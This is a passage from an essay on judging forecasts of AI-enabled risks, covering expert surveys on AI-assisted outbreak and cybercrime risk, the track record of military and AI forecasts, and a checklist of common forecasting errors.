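| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. If a forecaster quoted only the 1.25%, readers would think AI had made such an epidemic four times as likely. With the safeguards included, it is about a third more likely.

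The 0.4% forecast assumes, though, that developers protect their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, that the leading models are closed, and that the law requires companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. At least the second condition looks out of reach for now, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The forecast therefore applies to a world with better defenses than that of December 2026.

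The survey also provided an unintended check on its participants' forecasts. Most of them did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar event, an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate of the risk was again 0.3%, well below the 1.5% forecast earlier for the case where AI passes this test. The comparison is loose, because the groups were different and the question had changed slightly, but it suggests that the earlier forecast did not describe what people would believe once AI had passed. Perhaps people find the test less frightening when a model has passed it and nothing has happened.

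The same 77 people also predicted the result of the Active Site laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks, and 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters said 16%. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

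A median can make a group look more certain than it is. In the first round of the follow-up, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A policy that makes sense at 1% may be a waste of money at 0.005%, so anyone who uses the survey to assess a policy should test it at both figures.

For the criminal group, the closest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The rapid scenario doesn't limit the AI to criminals, so the $70 billion figure is roughly a forecast for shared access, and it is still 52% higher than the figure for slow progress. The experts' reasons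 included deception by deepfakes and personalised messages, which software patches do little to stop. The survey doesn't show how much improvement in defences each expert assumed.

### How accurate past forecasts were

Forecasters seem to be better at predicting which military technologies will exist than how those technologies will affect the balance between opponents. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated them quite accurate. Most of the famous failures were forecasts about opponents. Groves, who was right about the atomic bomb, was off by 16 years about when the Soviets would have one. Many generals before 1914 misjudged whom the machine gun would help, even though they knew how fast it fired.

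Recent forecasts about AI show something similar. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the project's own scenario, with most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. The scenario's error about the size of the lead matters more for forecasting one company's power. It put the top American company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the project now judged the real lead to be zero to two months. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, the lead in the scenario is an advantage of 1.8 to 5.9 times, and the revised lead is an advantage of at most 1.5 times.

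The same grading shows how much one input can matter. At 65% of the original pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would be complete by mid-2029. When the project also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, that date moved to mid-2030. These calculations predate the faster progress of 2026, so they are more useful as an example than as a current forecast.

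Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a comparable mistake in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected open models to fade and secret methods to give the United States a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of his eight main predictions as on track, including the growth in computing power and investment, four as still undecided, and only the one about open models as wrong. One commenter objected that open models were still far enough behind to give the leading companies a real advantage. The grader partly agreed, and had said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would reopen the verdict.

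Both of these forecasts overestimated the leader's lead, as Groves did. Shortening the predicted lead in every forecast would be rash, because the bomber and missile gap estimates erred in the opposite direction, and three or four well-known cases are a poor sample. It is safer to spend more time on who else will have the technology, since forecasters who predicted capability well have been weak at predicting this.

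An overall hit rate is less informative than it seems, because it depends on how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018, a hit rate of 48%. A forecaster who gives probabilities is easier to judge, because about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen.

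A single forecast of 36.5% can't be tested that way, since the theft will either happen or not, but its parts can be tested. A forecaster can write down in advance the probability that the banks will have the model by March, and the probability that they will have installed their patches by June. Both outcomes will be known before the theft, so the forecaster will find out early if the weights are wrong and can change them.

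### A checklist for someone else's forecast

The last column uses worked examples from this section and earlier ones to show how large each mistake can be.

| Does the forecast... | What in the text reveals it | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Give the technology to one side only? | The attacker has the model of 2027 and the defender has the security of today, or the defender never appears. | 60% instead of 36.5% |
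| Treat access as protection? | The text goes straight from "banks will have it too" to "so they will be safe", with no time for finding, repairing and installing. | 21.5% instead of 36.5% |
| Assume equal amounts? | It says that "both sides have AI" but gives no budgets, chips, copies or staff. | 50% instead of 77% |
| Ignore reactions? | Rivals have the same plans and spending at the end as at the start, however threatening the leader has become. | A lead of 10 instead of 6.7 |
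| Count one attacker where there are many? | It estimates what "an attacker" could do and uses that as the chance that the harm happens, without saying how many will try. | 0.001% instead of 63% |
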